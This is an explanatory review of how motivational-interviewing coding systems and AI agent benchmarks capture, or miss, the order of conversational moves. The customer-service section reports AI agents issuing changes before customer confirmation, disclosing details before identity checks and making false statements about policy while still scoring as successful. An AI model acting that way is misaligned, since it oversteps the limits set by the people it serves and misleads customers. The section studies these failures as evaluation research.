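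The manual has no single code for ask-offer-ask. Coders label each part separately, usually as a question, as giving information or, if the counsellor is really inviting the client's view, as seeking collaboration. The finished tally doesn't show whether the three parts belonged together. None of the manual's examples of the pattern contains all three parts. Two stop after the information, and one has both questions but no information.

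An older family of instruments records more of the order of moves. Under *Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC) 2.5*, by Houck, Moyers and colleagues, coders label every utterance by both counsellor and client, and the same code can appear several times in one turn. Advice gets one of two codes, ADP if given with permission or ADW if given without it. "You could ask your friends not to drink at your house" is advice without permission. If the counsellor first asks whether a suggestion would be all right, that request gets its own code, "emphasize control", and the advice after it is coded ADP.

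ADP on its own doesn't prove that the counsellor asked first. The client may have requested the advice, or the counsellor may have softened it with "This may or may not work for you". But anyone who has the full list of codes can check what came before the advice. Researchers can also use the list to count how often one code follows another, as they have done with a related system called MI-SCOPE.

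### What the global scores can hear

A coder giving a global score has heard the whole segment and can take order into account, as some of the guidance asks. A counsellor who gives equal weight to the pros and cons of change after the client has begun to lean towards changing can get a lower score for cultivating change talk. Reflecting both sides of a dilemma helps to soften sustain talk if the reflection ends with the side that favours change. The partnership score may be lower when a counsellor asks permission but carries on without waiting for the answer.

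One question in the manual is about the Rounder training tape, in which the counsellor's first 12 responses seem to acknowledge sustain talk, and the sustain talk then increases. Moyers and colleagues reply that sustain talk is often hard to soften before the counsellor and client have built a partnership, and that this counsellor softens it well later in the session. They tell coders to judge the session as a whole and consider "the pattern and momentum" of the client's language.

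Still, each global score is a single number, so it can't show which turns raised or lowered it. A 3 may mean steady, middling work or a mix of good and bad turns.

The parts of the system that reflect order also seem harder to apply consistently. In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2026), two trained coders labelled 100 transcripts. Their agreement was good to excellent except on rarer codes such as seeking collaboration, which is the typical code for a request for permission. The trial *Testing implementation support for evidence-based programs in community settings* used an earlier version of the MITI with five global scores. Researchers dropped all five because raters agreed too little, and measured quality only by the behaviour counts, which ignore order.

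That is one trial, and the instrument has a good reputation overall. *Virtual Standardized Patients vs Academic Training for Learning Motivational Interviewing Skills*, a randomised trial, describes the MITI as the criterion standard and reports that it has good psychometric properties. But coders generally need more than 40 hours of initial training to reach good agreement, according to *Primary care nurses' performance in motivational interviewing*, which used version 3.1.1.

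### What a random segment leaves out

Moyers and colleagues recommend 20-minute segments because coders of longer segments lost attention and found it harder to form global judgements. They recommend choosing segments at random so that the sample fairly represents the counselling across a clinical trial.

A random segment of a single session doesn't reliably show what happened in each phase. Suppose a session lasts an hour and the counsellor gives unwelcome advice in the fifth minute. A 20-minute segment can start at any point in the first 40 minutes, but it includes the advice only if it starts in the first five. If all starting points are equally likely, a coder has a one in eight chance of hearing the advice.

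The point where the segment starts can also change a code. If the counsellor asks permission just before the segment starts and gives advice just after it starts, the coder hears only the advice and will probably record persuasion without permission.

The four processes make this worse. Moyers and colleagues warn that an interview made up entirely of engaging or focusing will score lower because it contains no evoking. The opening of a well-ordered session could therefore score worse than its middle, and a segment containing only the first 12 responses on the Rounder tape would look like poor work. *Primary care nurses' performance in motivational interviewing* gives the first 20 minutes as the preferred segment to code under the older version. Always coding that segment makes sessions more comparable, but the coder may never hear the planning or find out whether it came too soon.

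### Scoring AI counsellors

Developers of AI counsellors have adopted these measures, especially the reflection-to-question ratio. Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2025), in *CAMI*, built a counsellor that infers how ready the client is to change, looks for a topic that might motivate them, chooses MI techniques and picks the best of several draft replies. They compared it with four simpler versions and rivals. Each counsellor had 190 text conversations with language models playing clients from real counselling transcripts. Other models labelled the counsellors' moves.

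Counsellors running on GPT-4o had ratios from 0.18 to 0.56, and those running on Llama 3.1 had ratios from 0.34 to 1.11. Human counsellors in good sessions reached 1.28. Yang and colleagues concluded that all the AI counsellors did poorly on this measure, although the best, CAMI on Llama, passed the threshold of 1. They read the conversations and found a question in almost every reply, which alone would keep the ratio at or below 1 under the MITI's counting rule.

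A low ratio shows that a counsellor asks many questions relative to how much it reflects, but not whether the questions came too early or did any harm. The same study measured how often the simulated client ended up more motivated to change. CAMI succeeded with 53% of clients on GPT-4o, where its ratio was 0.56, and with 51% on Llama, where its ratio was twice as high. Among the other Llama counsellors, one with a ratio of 0.97 succeeded 35% of the time and one with a ratio of 0.77 succeeded 42%.

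The ratio also varies between studies. In *MIThinker*, Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write out a counsellor's private reasoning before a larger model replies. The resulting counsellor's ratio was 1.13 on Llama and 1.17 on GPT-4o. But when they retested CAMI for comparison, its ratio was 0.83 on Llama, down from 1.11, and 0.76 on GPT-4o, up from 0.56. Differences of 0.2 or 0.3 between papers may therefore be weak evidence of differences between the counsellors.

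Jha and colleagues give the clearest example of high scores without a real sequence. They had three language models rewrite an addiction psychiatrist's side of 34 patient sessions, one reply at a time. For each reply, the model saw the original transcript up to that point, with the psychiatrist's earlier replies rather than its own. The researchers then combined the models' replies and coded them as sessions.

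The assembled transcripts don't record sessions that took place, but their reflection-to-question ratios ranged from 2.8 to 8.7, compared with 1.2 for the psychiatrist. At least 96% of their reflections were complex, compared with 39% of the psychiatrist's. In a published extract, one model tells the client in two consecutive replies that his father's drinking had crossed a line. A person would probably notice the repetition, but each reply can still count as a complex reflection. The global scores were also good, so even coders who read the whole transcript didn't mark it down much.

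Jha and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage may be an artefact of the measure. A simple "yeah" earns no code even when it is the most natural and helpful answer, while a complex reflection raises the score. The psychiatrist's typical reply was seven words long, and the models' ran from 27 to about 46.

### A simulated client with stages

Zhu and colleagues tried to make order count by building it into the client. Their simulated smokers, based on 83 profiles of real smokers, go through three stages of evoking. In the first, the counsellor must draw out at least one reason for quitting and one against. In the second, change talk must clearly outweigh sustain talk over recent turns. In the third, the client will discuss next steps, and the end goal is for the client to commit to one. If the counsellor asks about next steps before the third stage, the client refuses to discuss them, and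 ends the conversation if the counsellor keeps asking.

The three counsellors tested all ran on GPT-5.2. MINA was told to persuade and confront. MIBot's prompt emphasised reflective listening and drawing out change talk before planning. MI-Evoke had the same basic prompt as MIBot, but also received signals about the state of the conversation and chose its techniques from a fixed list.

| Counsellor | Reflection-to-question ratio | Share of complex reflections | Reached the end goal |
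|---|---|---|---|
| MINA | 0.17 | 68% | 0% |
| MIBot | 0.90 | 96% | 23% |
| MI-Evoke | 0.63 | 86% | 99% |

MIBot had a better ratio than MI-Evoke but far worse results. MINA persuaded or confronted an average of 12.5 times per conversation, yet still passed the MITI's threshold for a good share of complex reflections. With ordinary simulated clients, which have no stages, all three counsellors reached the end goal at least 89% of the time. These clients will agree to a plan at any point, so testing with them doesn't show whether a counsellor proposed it too soon.

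This is good evidence that the ratio can miss failures that matter under the staged rules, but much weaker evidence that the stages matter to real smokers, because Zhu and colleagues wrote the required order into the client. MI-Evoke also had an unfair advantage in this test because its signals came from the same system that decided when the client would move on.

MIBot may also have failed because it focused on the clients' reasons against quitting, which is a matter of content as much as order. It drew out 90% of their recorded reasons against quitting but only 32% of their reasons for it, while MI-Evoke drew out about half of each. Zhu and colleagues didn't test a counsellor that covered the same reasons as MI-Evoke in a different order.

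## What follows what in motivational interviewing sessions

Zhu's simulated smokers resist early planning because they are instructed to. Researchers use *sequential analysis* to find out how real clients respond to a counsellor's moves. They label every statement in a recorded session by type and count how often each type follows another.

### Turning a session into pairs of codes

Martin, Moyers and colleagues designed the *Motivational Interviewing Sequential Code for Observing Process Exchanges (MI-SCOPE)* for this purpose. One person divides the session transcript into utterances, then another listens to the recording and gives each utterance exactly one code. Statements for or against change always count separately, even when they repeat each other. In one of the manual's examples, a client says in four slightly different ways that he can't quit, which counts as four utterances. A therapist's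 questions "Why haven't you quit smoking? Are you ever gonna quit?" count as one utterance.

Asking permission and giving advice have separate codes, and the code for asking permission takes priority over the code for a question. The finished list therefore shows whether the therapist asked permission before or after advising, which the tally in the MITI does not.

Suppose a therapist says to a man who drinks on Fridays, "You'd like to be awake for the football." He replies, "I hate missing it. I need to cut down." The therapist asks, "Could I suggest something?" and he says, "Go on." The therapist says, "You could keep less beer in the house," and he answers, "I like having it there." The codes, in order, are reflection, change talk, change talk, permission seeking, neutral, advice and sustain talk.

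Each code forms a pair with the one after it, so these seven codes make six pairs. A transition table has a row for each first code and a column for each second code, and each cell contains the number of times that pair occurred. Researchers often keep only the pairs that go from therapist to client. The example has three: reflection then change talk, permission seeking then neutral, and advice then sustain talk. None of them links permission seeking to advice, because the client's "Go on" comes in between.

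The full system has 46 codes, so its table has 46 × 46 = 2,116 cells. Martin and colleagues recommend an expected count of at least 3 in each cell, which would take 6,348 pairs even if every code were equally common, but an hour-long session has about 200 utterances. They therefore suggest merging the codes into eight groups when analysing a single session, which leaves 64 cells.

Merging behaviours into groups removes some of the information about order. The suggested grouping puts permission seeking with affirming (saying something positive about the client), supporting and emphasising the client's control. It puts advice with confronting and warning, as discouraged behaviours, whether or not the therapist asked permission first.

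### One cell of the table

Apodaca, Jackson and colleagues (2016), in *Which Individual Therapist Behaviors Elicit Client Change Talk and Sustain Talk*, analysed the sessions of 92 American college students, each required to see a counsellor once after an alcohol-related incident. Eight therapists led the sessions. The researchers labelled 29,673 utterances with an early version of the MISC, the older coding system described above.

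The published totals include 10,533 cases in which a client's utterance came directly after a therapist's. In 1,827 of these cases, the therapist had just asked an open question, which allows a wide range of answers. In 3,177 of the 10,533 cases, the client responded with change talk. The other figures in this table are calculated from the published totals.

| Therapist's utterance | Client responds with change talk | Client responds with something else | Total |
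|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | 741 | 1,086 | 1,827 |
| Anything else | 2,436 | 6,270 | 8,706 |
| Total | 3,177 | 7,356 | 10,533 |

The *transition probability* is the fraction of utterances of one kind that are followed by another kind. Change talk followed 741 of 1,827 open questions, a transition probability of 0.41.

To judge whether 741 is a lot, the researchers compared it with the number expected if the therapist's utterance made no difference. Change talk made up 3,177/10,533, or 30%, of all responses, so it should have followed about 30% of open questions:

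1,827 × 3,177/10,533 ≈ 551.

Change talk therefore followed open questions on 190 more occasions than chance predicts, or about a third more often. The *odds ratio* measures the same association by dividing the odds of change talk after an open question (741 to 1,086, or 0.68) by the odds after anything else (2,436 to 6,270, or 0.39). The result is 1.76, where 1 would mean no association. The probability of change talk was 41% after an open question and 28% after anything else, so change talk was about 45% more likely after an open question, not 76% more likely.

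### Talking about drinking and talking for change

The next table shows the responses to the main kinds of therapist utterance. The last column gives the share of non-neutral responses that favoured change, calculated from the published counts.

| Therapist's utterance | Change talk | Sustain talk | Neutral | Change talk as a share of change and sustain talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | 41% | 20% | 39% | 67% |
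| Affirmation | 40% | 5% | 55% | 88% |
| Complex reflection | 37% | 16% | 47% | 69% |
| Simple reflection | 37% | 16% | 47% | 70% |
| Closed question | 23% | 7% | 70% | 76% |
| Giving information | 15% | 6% | 79% | 72% |
| All utterances | 30% | 12% | 57% | 71% |

Open questions and reflections led to more change talk than average, but also to more sustain talk. For open questions, the odds ratio was higher for sustain talk (2.09) than for change talk (1.76). Of the responses to open questions in which clients argued for or against changing their drinking, 67% favoured change, slightly below the overall figure of 71%.

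Clients mostly responded neutrally to closed questions, such as how many drinks someone had that night, and to being given information. This pattern also appears outside MI. Magill, Walthers and colleagues (2016), in *Therapist and Client Discussions of Drinking and Coping*, analysed 104,852 transitions from 484 sessions of three alcohol treatments, only one of them based on MI. Teaching and advising roughly halved the odds that the client would next talk about changing or not changing their drinking.

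One reason for the extra sustain talk is that the codes Apodaca and colleagues used don't record what a question or reflection was about. "What do you enjoy about drinking?" and "What worries you about drinking?" are both open questions. The sessions also included an exercise on the pros and cons of alcohol, in which therapists asked for both. A student asked to list the good things about drinking could hardly answer without sustain talk.

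Studies that record whether each question and reflection leans toward or away from change find a much sharper pattern. In *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Smoking Cessation*, which covers 109 sessions with heart patients, change talk followed 76% of reflections about quitting and 66% of questions about it. Sustain talk followed 58% of reflections about continuing to smoke and the same share of questions about it.

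Part of this is just people answering questions. Someone asked for reasons to quit will usually give some, and coders will label them change talk. Agreeing with a reflection can count too. One example of change talk in Gosens, de Jonge and colleagues (2026), *The Language of Change Among Individuals With Mild Intellectual Disability*, is the word "Yes", said after the therapist had supplied the whole argument by stating that the client wanted to stop smoking cannabis completely.

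### When approved behaviour made no difference

Gosens and colleagues used MI-SCOPE to code 35 sessions with four people with mild intellectual disability or borderline intellectual functioning who were in treatment for alcohol or cannabis use. Change talk followed "MI-consistent" behaviour, the kind that MI recommends, 44 times out of 412, against 43 expected by chance, although the researchers had expected this behaviour to lead to change talk. The other results were closer to those of earlier studies, with change talk following 52% of questions and 37% of reflections about change.

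This is partly because the two studies defined MI-consistent behaviour differently. Gosens and colleagues analysed questions and reflections separately, which left affirming, supporting, emphasising control, seeking permission and advising with permission in the MI-consistent category. Apodaca and colleagues included open questions and reflections, which made up nearly all of the MI-consistent utterances in their transition table. Their odds ratio of 2.37 for change talk after MI-consistent behaviour is therefore mostly a result about questions and reflections.

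The evidence on the remaining behaviours is mixed. *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence*, a study of 66 sessions with patients with schizophrenia, also found that neutral statements followed behaviours such as affirming and emphasising control about nine times out of ten. But in the three alcohol treatments, a group of behaviours that included affirming and expressing empathy raised change talk and reduced sustain talk about drinking. Affirmations had a similar effect in the student sessions, but that finding is based on 144 responses. Even in Gosens's study, clients argued against change only 13 times after MI-consistent behaviour, compared with the 25 times expected by chance.

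Seeking permission is badly suited to this kind of test. Clients usually answer "Could I suggest something?" with "yes" or "go on", which is neutral. Asking permission is meant to make the client more receptive to the advice that follows, so any benefit should appear in the response to that advice. A table of immediate responses pairs the request with the "yes" and the later response with the advice alone.

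### Runs of change talk

One client may make ten statements in favour of change ("change talk") in a row, while another scatters ten among ten objections. The count is the same, but the first client seems to be moving toward change. Researchers have therefore looked at runs of change talk, in which one statement leads to another.

The student sessions contain signs of such runs, although Apodaca and colleagues analysed only clients' responses to therapists. Clients made 4,767 statements of change talk, but only 3,177 appear in the transition table. Most of the other 1,590 presumably followed another statement by the client. By the same subtraction, about 2,590 client utterances of all kinds did not come directly after a therapist's, and about 61% of these were change talk. That share is well above the 41% after open questions and higher than after any other therapist move.

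These figures can't show whether the previous statement was also change talk, but they fit the idea that a client's last statement predicts the next one better than the therapist's behavior does. Coding rules may exaggerate the effect. Under MI-SCOPE's rules, for example, a client who says the same thing four times is counted as making four utterances in a row, while four neutral sentences on one topic may count as one.

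*Within-Session Communication Patterns Predict Alcohol Treatment Outcomes* (Houck and Moyers, 2015) linked runs of change talk to later drinking. A therapist who wants a long run may do best to say little once it has started, but a grader who gives points for each good reply would not reward that restraint.

Runs of similar client statements also complicate the results for reflections. A therapist can reflect change talk only after the client has produced some. If clients tend to keep arguing for or against change for several statements in a row, change talk will often follow such a reflection even if the reflection has no effect. A fairer test would take clients' statements of change talk and compare what follows when the therapist reflects them with what follows when the therapist does something else.

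### From speech to drinking

Change talk matters to researchers mainly because it might lead to change. The hypothesis is that the therapist's behaviour leads clients to argue for change, and that clients then drink less because they have heard themselves make that argument.

In *From in-session behaviors to drinking outcomes* (2009), Moyers, Martin and colleagues coded 118 sessions from Project MATCH, a large American trial of alcohol treatments. They found that specific therapist behaviours predicted change talk, which in turn predicted drinking. Magill and colleagues reported in 2016 that clients who voiced more change talk in the first session drank less in the fifth week of treatment, and that their weekly drinking followed a better course up to then. The research centre's own summary, CASAA's *Project PREMIR*, reports support for this chain at the end of treatment, but says change talk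 accounted for only a small part of the differences in drinking.

*Client language as a mediator of motivational interviewing efficacy*, an earlier pair of studies by the same group, found that change talk predicted outcomes even after allowing for how serious clients' problems were at the start. This helps answer the objection that people with milder problems both talk more hopefully and do better. Differences in motivation could still explain the result, since someone who has already decided to drink less may say so in the session and then do it, whatever the therapist says.

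Not all studies support the second link. In an earlier analysis of the student sessions, sustain talk predicted heavier drinking afterwards, but change talk did not predict how much students drank. Gaume, Bertholet and colleagues (2012), in *How does brief motivational intervention work?*, found that MI-consistent behaviour by counsellors predicted more change talk among young men. The overall amount of change talk did not predict how much the men drank six months later, although statements about being able, wanting or needing to change did. Hogan, Catley and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms of Motivational Interviewing for Antiretroviral Medication Adherence in People with HIV*, found no link between any kind of client speech and whether 62 patients took their medication on time.

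*A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and Borsari, 2018) combined the results of studies on alcohol, drugs, gambling, diet and other behaviours. As Hogan and colleagues summarise it, the meta-analysis found that MI-consistent behaviour was associated with much more change talk and more sustain talk. The *proportion* of change talk, meaning change talk divided by the total of change and sustain talk, predicted whether people changed, but the amount of change talk did not. More sustain talk was associated with slightly worse outcomes.

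If the proportion is what matters, open questions look less useful than the 41% in the table above suggests, because the share of change talk after them was slightly below average. But this proportion, like the reflection-to-question ratio, does not depend on the order of the statements.

### Effects two steps later

A therapist's remark may take time to have an effect. Brown, Masterson and colleagues (2018), in *Therapist–Client Interactions in Motivational Interviewing*, looked at the client's next utterance and the one after that, using a simplified version of MI-SCOPE. They separated *preparatory* talk, such as giving reasons for change, from *commitment* talk, such as promising to stop. The 20 sessions came from a British alcohol trial and involved only clients who had become readier to change between their first and second sessions.

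Open questions and complex reflections led to more preparatory talk straight away, at 51% and 42%. No therapist behaviour was significantly associated with commitment in the client's next utterance. In the utterance after that, complex reflections were followed by significantly more strong commitment than expected. Brown and colleagues suggest that clients need time to think about a complex reflection before they commit.

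The evidence for a delay is weak, however. The probability of strong commitment after a complex reflection was 4% for both the next utterance and the one after. Only the second figure was statistically significant, partly because strong commitment was rarer at that point after some other behaviours. The sample had 813 complex reflections, so 4% is about 33 statements. The therapist had usually spoken again before the client's second utterance, and the table doesn't show what the therapist said.

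Brown and colleagues also found that the number of complex reflections in a session predicted the number of strong commitments. They considered the sample adequate because it contained hundreds of utterances of each type, but their reported statistics show that they tested five therapist behaviours on 20 data points, one per session. Session length could also explain the link, since longer sessions may contain more of both.

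The paper's discussion raises the possibility that complex reflections draw out commitment only because of what the therapist did earlier in the session. If so, a therapist who used only complex reflections would draw out much less commitment. An analysis that looks two steps ahead can't test this, because it starts from a single therapist utterance and ignores everything before it.

### What pooled pairs can hide

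Most of these studies pool the pairs from all their clients and test them as if they were independent. But answers from the same person are more alike than answers from different people, so 10,533 pairs from 92 people contain less information than 10,533 independent observations. The confidence intervals are therefore probably too narrow. The problem is worse in Gosens's study, which draws thousands of pairs from four people.

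Pooling clients' data can even create an association that holds for none of them. Suppose a keen client responds with change talk half the time and a reluctant client a tenth of the time, whatever the therapist does. The therapist asks the keen client 80 open questions and 20 closed ones, and the reluctant client 20 open and 80 closed.

| Client | Change talk after open questions | Change talk after closed questions |
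|---|---|---|
| Keen | 40 of 80 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Reluctant | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Both together | 42 of 100 (42%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

The pooled figures look much like those from the student sessions, where change talk followed 41% of open questions and 23% of closed ones. But in this example, the type of question makes no difference to either client. Analysing each client separately before combining the results would avoid the error.

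The therapist in the example asks more open questions of the person who responds well to them, and real therapists may do the same. Magill, Stout and Apodaca (2012), in *Therapist effects on client drinking across four motivational interviewing sessions*, found an unexpected negative effect when therapists focused on clients' mixed feelings or assessed their goals and drinking. They suggest that therapists may have been reacting to clients who were still drinking. Hogan and colleagues likewise suspect that therapists and clients influence each other.

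The stage of the session can mislead in the same way. Therapists in the student sessions followed a planned order. They began with the incident, moved on to the pros and cons of drinking and the views of friends and family, presented a feedback report, and ended with the future and, for students who wanted one, a plan for change. Presenting the report meant giving a lot of information, such as how a student's drinking compared with other people's. Students probably made more arguments for and against drinking while discussing its pros and cons, whatever the therapist had just said. In a table that covers the whole session, this difference between stages would look like a difference between what follows information and what follows open questions.

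Apodaca and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't show whether the timing of change talk matters. They suggest that a lot of both change talk and sustain talk may be useful early in a session, provided that sustain talk falls and change talk rises later. Gaume, Magill and colleagues (2013), in *Within-session changes in therapist and client behaviors*, designed a study that could detect such a pattern. They divided 174 sessions with young Swiss men into thirds, and split the men by whether their drinking fell by more than the average in an untreated group. This is the same approach as the phase rules described earlier.

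Recordings of trained therapists also contain too few mistakes to study. Across the 92 student sessions, therapists made only 69 MI-inconsistent utterances, such as warnings and advice without permission, and none was a confrontation. Clients responded directly to 21 of them, and change talk followed 6 times, close to the 6.3 expected. The published odds ratio for this pair, 0.09, must be a misprint, since it lies outside its own confidence interval of 0.36 to 2.39, and the counts give 0.93. The finding of no significant effect is weak evidence on whether confronting or warning clients does harm.

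### Changing what therapists do

The surest way to separate a therapist's influence from what a client would have said anyway is to decide in advance what the therapist will do. In *Chasing Change Talk* (Glynn and Moyers, 2010), therapists alternated within a single session between drawing out change talk and doing a functional analysis, which examines the circumstances and consequences of a person's drinking. The clients, students concerned about their drinking, produced more change talk when therapists tried to draw it out.

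The same clients took part in both kinds of conversation, so differences between keen and reluctant people can't explain the result, and the therapists didn't switch style because of something a client had said. But each style involves many behaviours, so the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered. Therapists who were trying to draw out change talk would also have asked for it more directly. The result is good evidence that therapists can influence what clients say, but it doesn't show that the influence lasts beyond the session.

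In *A Randomized Controlled Trial to Influence Client Language in Substance Use Disorder Treatment*, Moyers and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned practising clinicians to ordinary MI training or to a version that put more emphasis on clients' language. Clients of the clinicians in the second group expressed less sustain talk but no more change talk. That would still raise the proportion of change talk, the measure that predicted outcomes in the meta-analysis. The result also suggests that clinicians find it easier to stop prompting sustain talk than to elicit change talk.

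### The order of the therapist's own moves

Most of this research tests which kind of client speech follows a therapist's move, and little of it tests the order of the therapist's own moves, such as reflecting before asking a question. Both experiments changed the therapist's general approach but did not control the order of individual moves. Feng's experiments on advice varied the order of the helper's moves, but they used imagined conversations.

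The usual transition table leaves out pairs of consecutive therapist moves. If a therapist reflects and then asks an open question in the same turn, the table includes only the question and the client's answer. In the student sessions, therapists made 4,954 reflections, and 3,728 of them came directly before a client's utterance. Most of the other 1,226, about a quarter of the total, presumably came just before something else the therapist said. The published table can't show whether reflecting first improved the client's response to what the therapist said next.

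A researcher could answer this from the original codes by comparing responses to open questions asked after a reflection with responses to all other open questions. The comparison would have to be within the same client and stage of the session, for the reasons above. It would also need more data. With eight groups of codes, there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible sequences of three, so an expected count of 3 for each would take at least 1,536 sequences. No single session is that long, but many of these studies have several times that number in total.

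Recordings are much less promising for studying the rule that a counsellor should ask permission before giving advice, because therapists trained in MI rarely give advice. Across all 92 student sessions, Apodaca and colleagues counted 66 pieces of advice, 18 with permission and 48 without.

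## Customer-service procedures with a required order

Customer-service companies set the order of steps themselves, so they don't need recordings to decide whether permission should come first. A bank may require its staff to verify a caller's identity before disclosing account details, and to get the caller's confirmation before changing anything. An employee who discloses details before verifying the caller has broken the rule, even if the caller turns out to be genuine. Nobody has to show that the order helps, so the difficult part is checking whether staff followed it.

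### From a written procedure to a graph

*SOPBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents, which are language models that can act through software tools, follow standard operating procedures. The first version of the paper, *AgentOrca* (2025), describes the method.

Each customer request calls for one "service action", such as transferring money. The action has one or more preconditions, each with tools that can check it. Preconditions combine in four ways, shown here with examples from a motor-vehicle office.

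| Combination | Example |
|---|---|
| Single | Renew a vehicle only if it has valid insurance |
| And | Schedule a driving test only if the user is at least 16 and has passed the knowledge test |
| Or | Accept the user's identity on either a password or a social security number |
| Chain | Before renewing insurance, verify first that the user has a registered vehicle, then that the vehicle has insurance |

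All four put the checks before the action, but only a chain sets the order of the checks. A check can also have its own preconditions, such as logging the customer in.

Li and colleagues wrote every procedure twice, in English for the agent and in program code for the grader. An agent passes only if it takes no action whose preconditions the code finds unmet, its final database matches the one the code produces, and its path fits a directed graph that links each action to the checks it requires. The researchers added the graph because agents can guess. An agent that books a driving test for a qualified 17-year-old without looking anything up leaves the same database as one that checked.

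On the first version's 663 tasks, GPT-4o passed 69%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 49% and Llama 3.1 70B 31%. The most common error was failing to follow the required routine. The revised version covers 18 models on over 900 tests. Reasoning models such as o4-mini-high did best, while other powerful models passed 30% to 50%.

Newer models do better, at least with help. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Compile, Then Page*, reran 125 of the banking tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 70% with the official English rules, 86% when the researchers compiled the rules into step-by-step pseudo-code, and 93% when a program also showed it only the part of the pseudo-code it was working on. Nearly all the improvement came from requests the agent should refuse, where its success rate rose from 69% to 100%.

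Showing only the current part harmed weaker models, with GPT-4o-mini dropping from 75% to 49%. But in 19 of its 64 failures, the model reached the right final state without violating any constraint and failed only the test of its path. It tended to keep running checks after completing the action. A precedence rule wouldn't penalise that, so a low score on SOPBench doesn't always mean the agent acted too soon.

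### The right result in the wrong order

Many other tests mainly grade the result. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), an agent talks to a simulated customer of a shop or an airline. The agent scores 1 if the final database matches the only correct outcome and its messages contain all required facts, such as a refund amount, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a customer wants to return a water bottle, and the shop requires agents to get the customer's confirmation before issuing a return. One agent asks the customer to confirm the return and the refund to their credit card, gets a yes, and issues the return. Another agent issues the return first, then asks and gets a yes. Both databases end up with the same return, so both agents score 1. But if the customer had said no, the second agent would already have made the change. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can get full marks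 after issuing a return without confirmation.

Disclosures are even harder to catch from the final database state. Reading out a customer's address doesn't change the database, so the final state doesn't show whether the agent did it before the identity check, or at all.

Later tests in this family have kept the approach. *τ²-Bench* (2025) can also check whether each expected action occurs somewhere in the conversation, but not when it occurs. UI-TAU Bench, introduced in *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), requires the final database to match the correct one exactly.

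An evaluation can grade the conversation as well as the result without grading the order of its moves. In *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026), an LLM judge scores dialogues on consistency, relevance, efficiency, correctness and adaptability, but not on order. Adaptability comes closest, since it covers how an agent handles vague requests, but it has only 10% of the weight. Efficiency has 20% and rewards fewer turns, so an agent that stops to ask for confirmation could lose marks. This matters little for the paper's tasks, which include finding out when a basketball game is, but the same scoring would be a poor fit for a bank.

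### How much of the gap is about order

Agents often break rules in conversations that are graded as successful. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) regraded the successful conversations of three models on τ-bench and found that 27% to 78% broke at least one requirement. In *CXBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on 120 tasks in regulated fields such as banking and insurance. The agents reached the right outcome in 69% of runs, but only 14% also passed the process checks.

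Most of these failures may have little to do with order. In the airline cases that Cao and colleagues examined by hand, only 24% to 35% of each model's violations were actions that broke policy. Many of the others were false statements about the policy or the customer's booking. On CXBench, 466 runs had the right outcome but failed on process. Only 137 of them broke a fixed rule; these rules cover order, tool permissions and whether the submitted details match the confirmed ones. Only an LLM judge rejected the other 329, although its checklist also includes some questions about order. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports violations in 48 of 58 conversations with perfect scores on τ²-Bench. Across all the model's conversations, the most common violation was sending the customer a message and calling a tool at the same time.

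The gap can also be small. *One Step at a Time* (2026) used SOP-Bench, a different benchmark with a similar name, to compare a model's accuracy on all runs with its accuracy on runs that followed the procedure. The two differed by 0.1 to 4.2 percentage points. However, a run counted as following the procedure if it scored at least 0.5 on a measure of coverage, which seems lenient.

*From Evidence to Action* (2026) puts the idea of precedence directly into its scoring. An action a is supported only if every requirement r in its list R(a) was established before it:

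Supported(a) ⇔ for all r ∈ R(a), r is established before a.

The best system scored 98% when graded only on its final decision, but between 60% and 66% under four stricter protocols. These protocols also check that the system used the right tools on the right accounts, so order explains only part of the drop.

### A state machine for the identity rule

A program can check a precedence rule without storing the conversation. One such rule is that an agent must not disclose account details (D) until an identity check has succeeded (V). A *state machine* for this rule reads one labelled move at a time and is always in one of three states.

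| Current state | After V | After D | After any other move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Verified | Breached | Unverified |
| Verified | Verified | Verified | Verified |
| Breached | Breached | Breached | Breached |

Suppose a caller asks for her balance. The agent asks for her password, she gives it, the bank's system reports a match, and the agent reads out the balance. The machine starts in "unverified" and moves to "verified" at the match (V), so the disclosure passes. If the agent reads out the balance first, the machine moves to "breached" and stays there even if a later check succeeds.

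Confirmation needs a slightly different state machine, because one identity check can cover a whole call but a customer's "yes" covers only the change she was asked about. The machine should return to "unconfirmed" after each completed change, or one yes would permit every later change. The yes must also match the change being made. In the default mode of *CXBench*, the agent can only prepare a draft, and separate software submits it if the details match those the customer confirmed. This prevents the agent from submitting too early, so no penalty for that is needed.

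### Using the rule as a reward

A *reward machine* is a state machine that also gives a reward at each step. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) develops the idea from their 2018 paper. In one example, an agent moves around an office building and earns a reward of 1 for delivering coffee without stepping on any decorations. The agent earns 1 on reaching the office if it has already collected the coffee and nothing if it hasn't, even though its location is the same in both cases.

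A simple reward machine has a finite set of states U, a starting state u₀, a set of final states, and two functions. A separate *labelling function* turns each event into a set of labels σ. If the machine is in state u, then

next state = δᵤ(u, σ) and reward = δᵣ(u, σ).

For the identity rule, a designer could set δᵣ(verified, D) = 1 and δᵣ(unverified, D) = −1, with 0 for everything else. The episode should end at the first disclosure, so the agent can't get more reward by repeating the balance. The sentence "Your balance is £240" then gets a reward of 1 after a successful check and −1 before it.

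A Markov reward can enforce a rule about order only if the state records what has already happened. The machine's state u provides that record. The program learns from the pair (s, u), where s is the state of the conversation, and the reward no longer depends on anything earlier. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes the machine's role as keeping enough memory to make the reward Markovian again.

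When a language model receives the whole transcript, it already has this information, and the machine is mainly useful for calculating the reward consistently and with little compute. The machine doesn't solve the credit assignment problem, because the identity check earns a reward of 0 and training still has to connect it with the later reward of 1.

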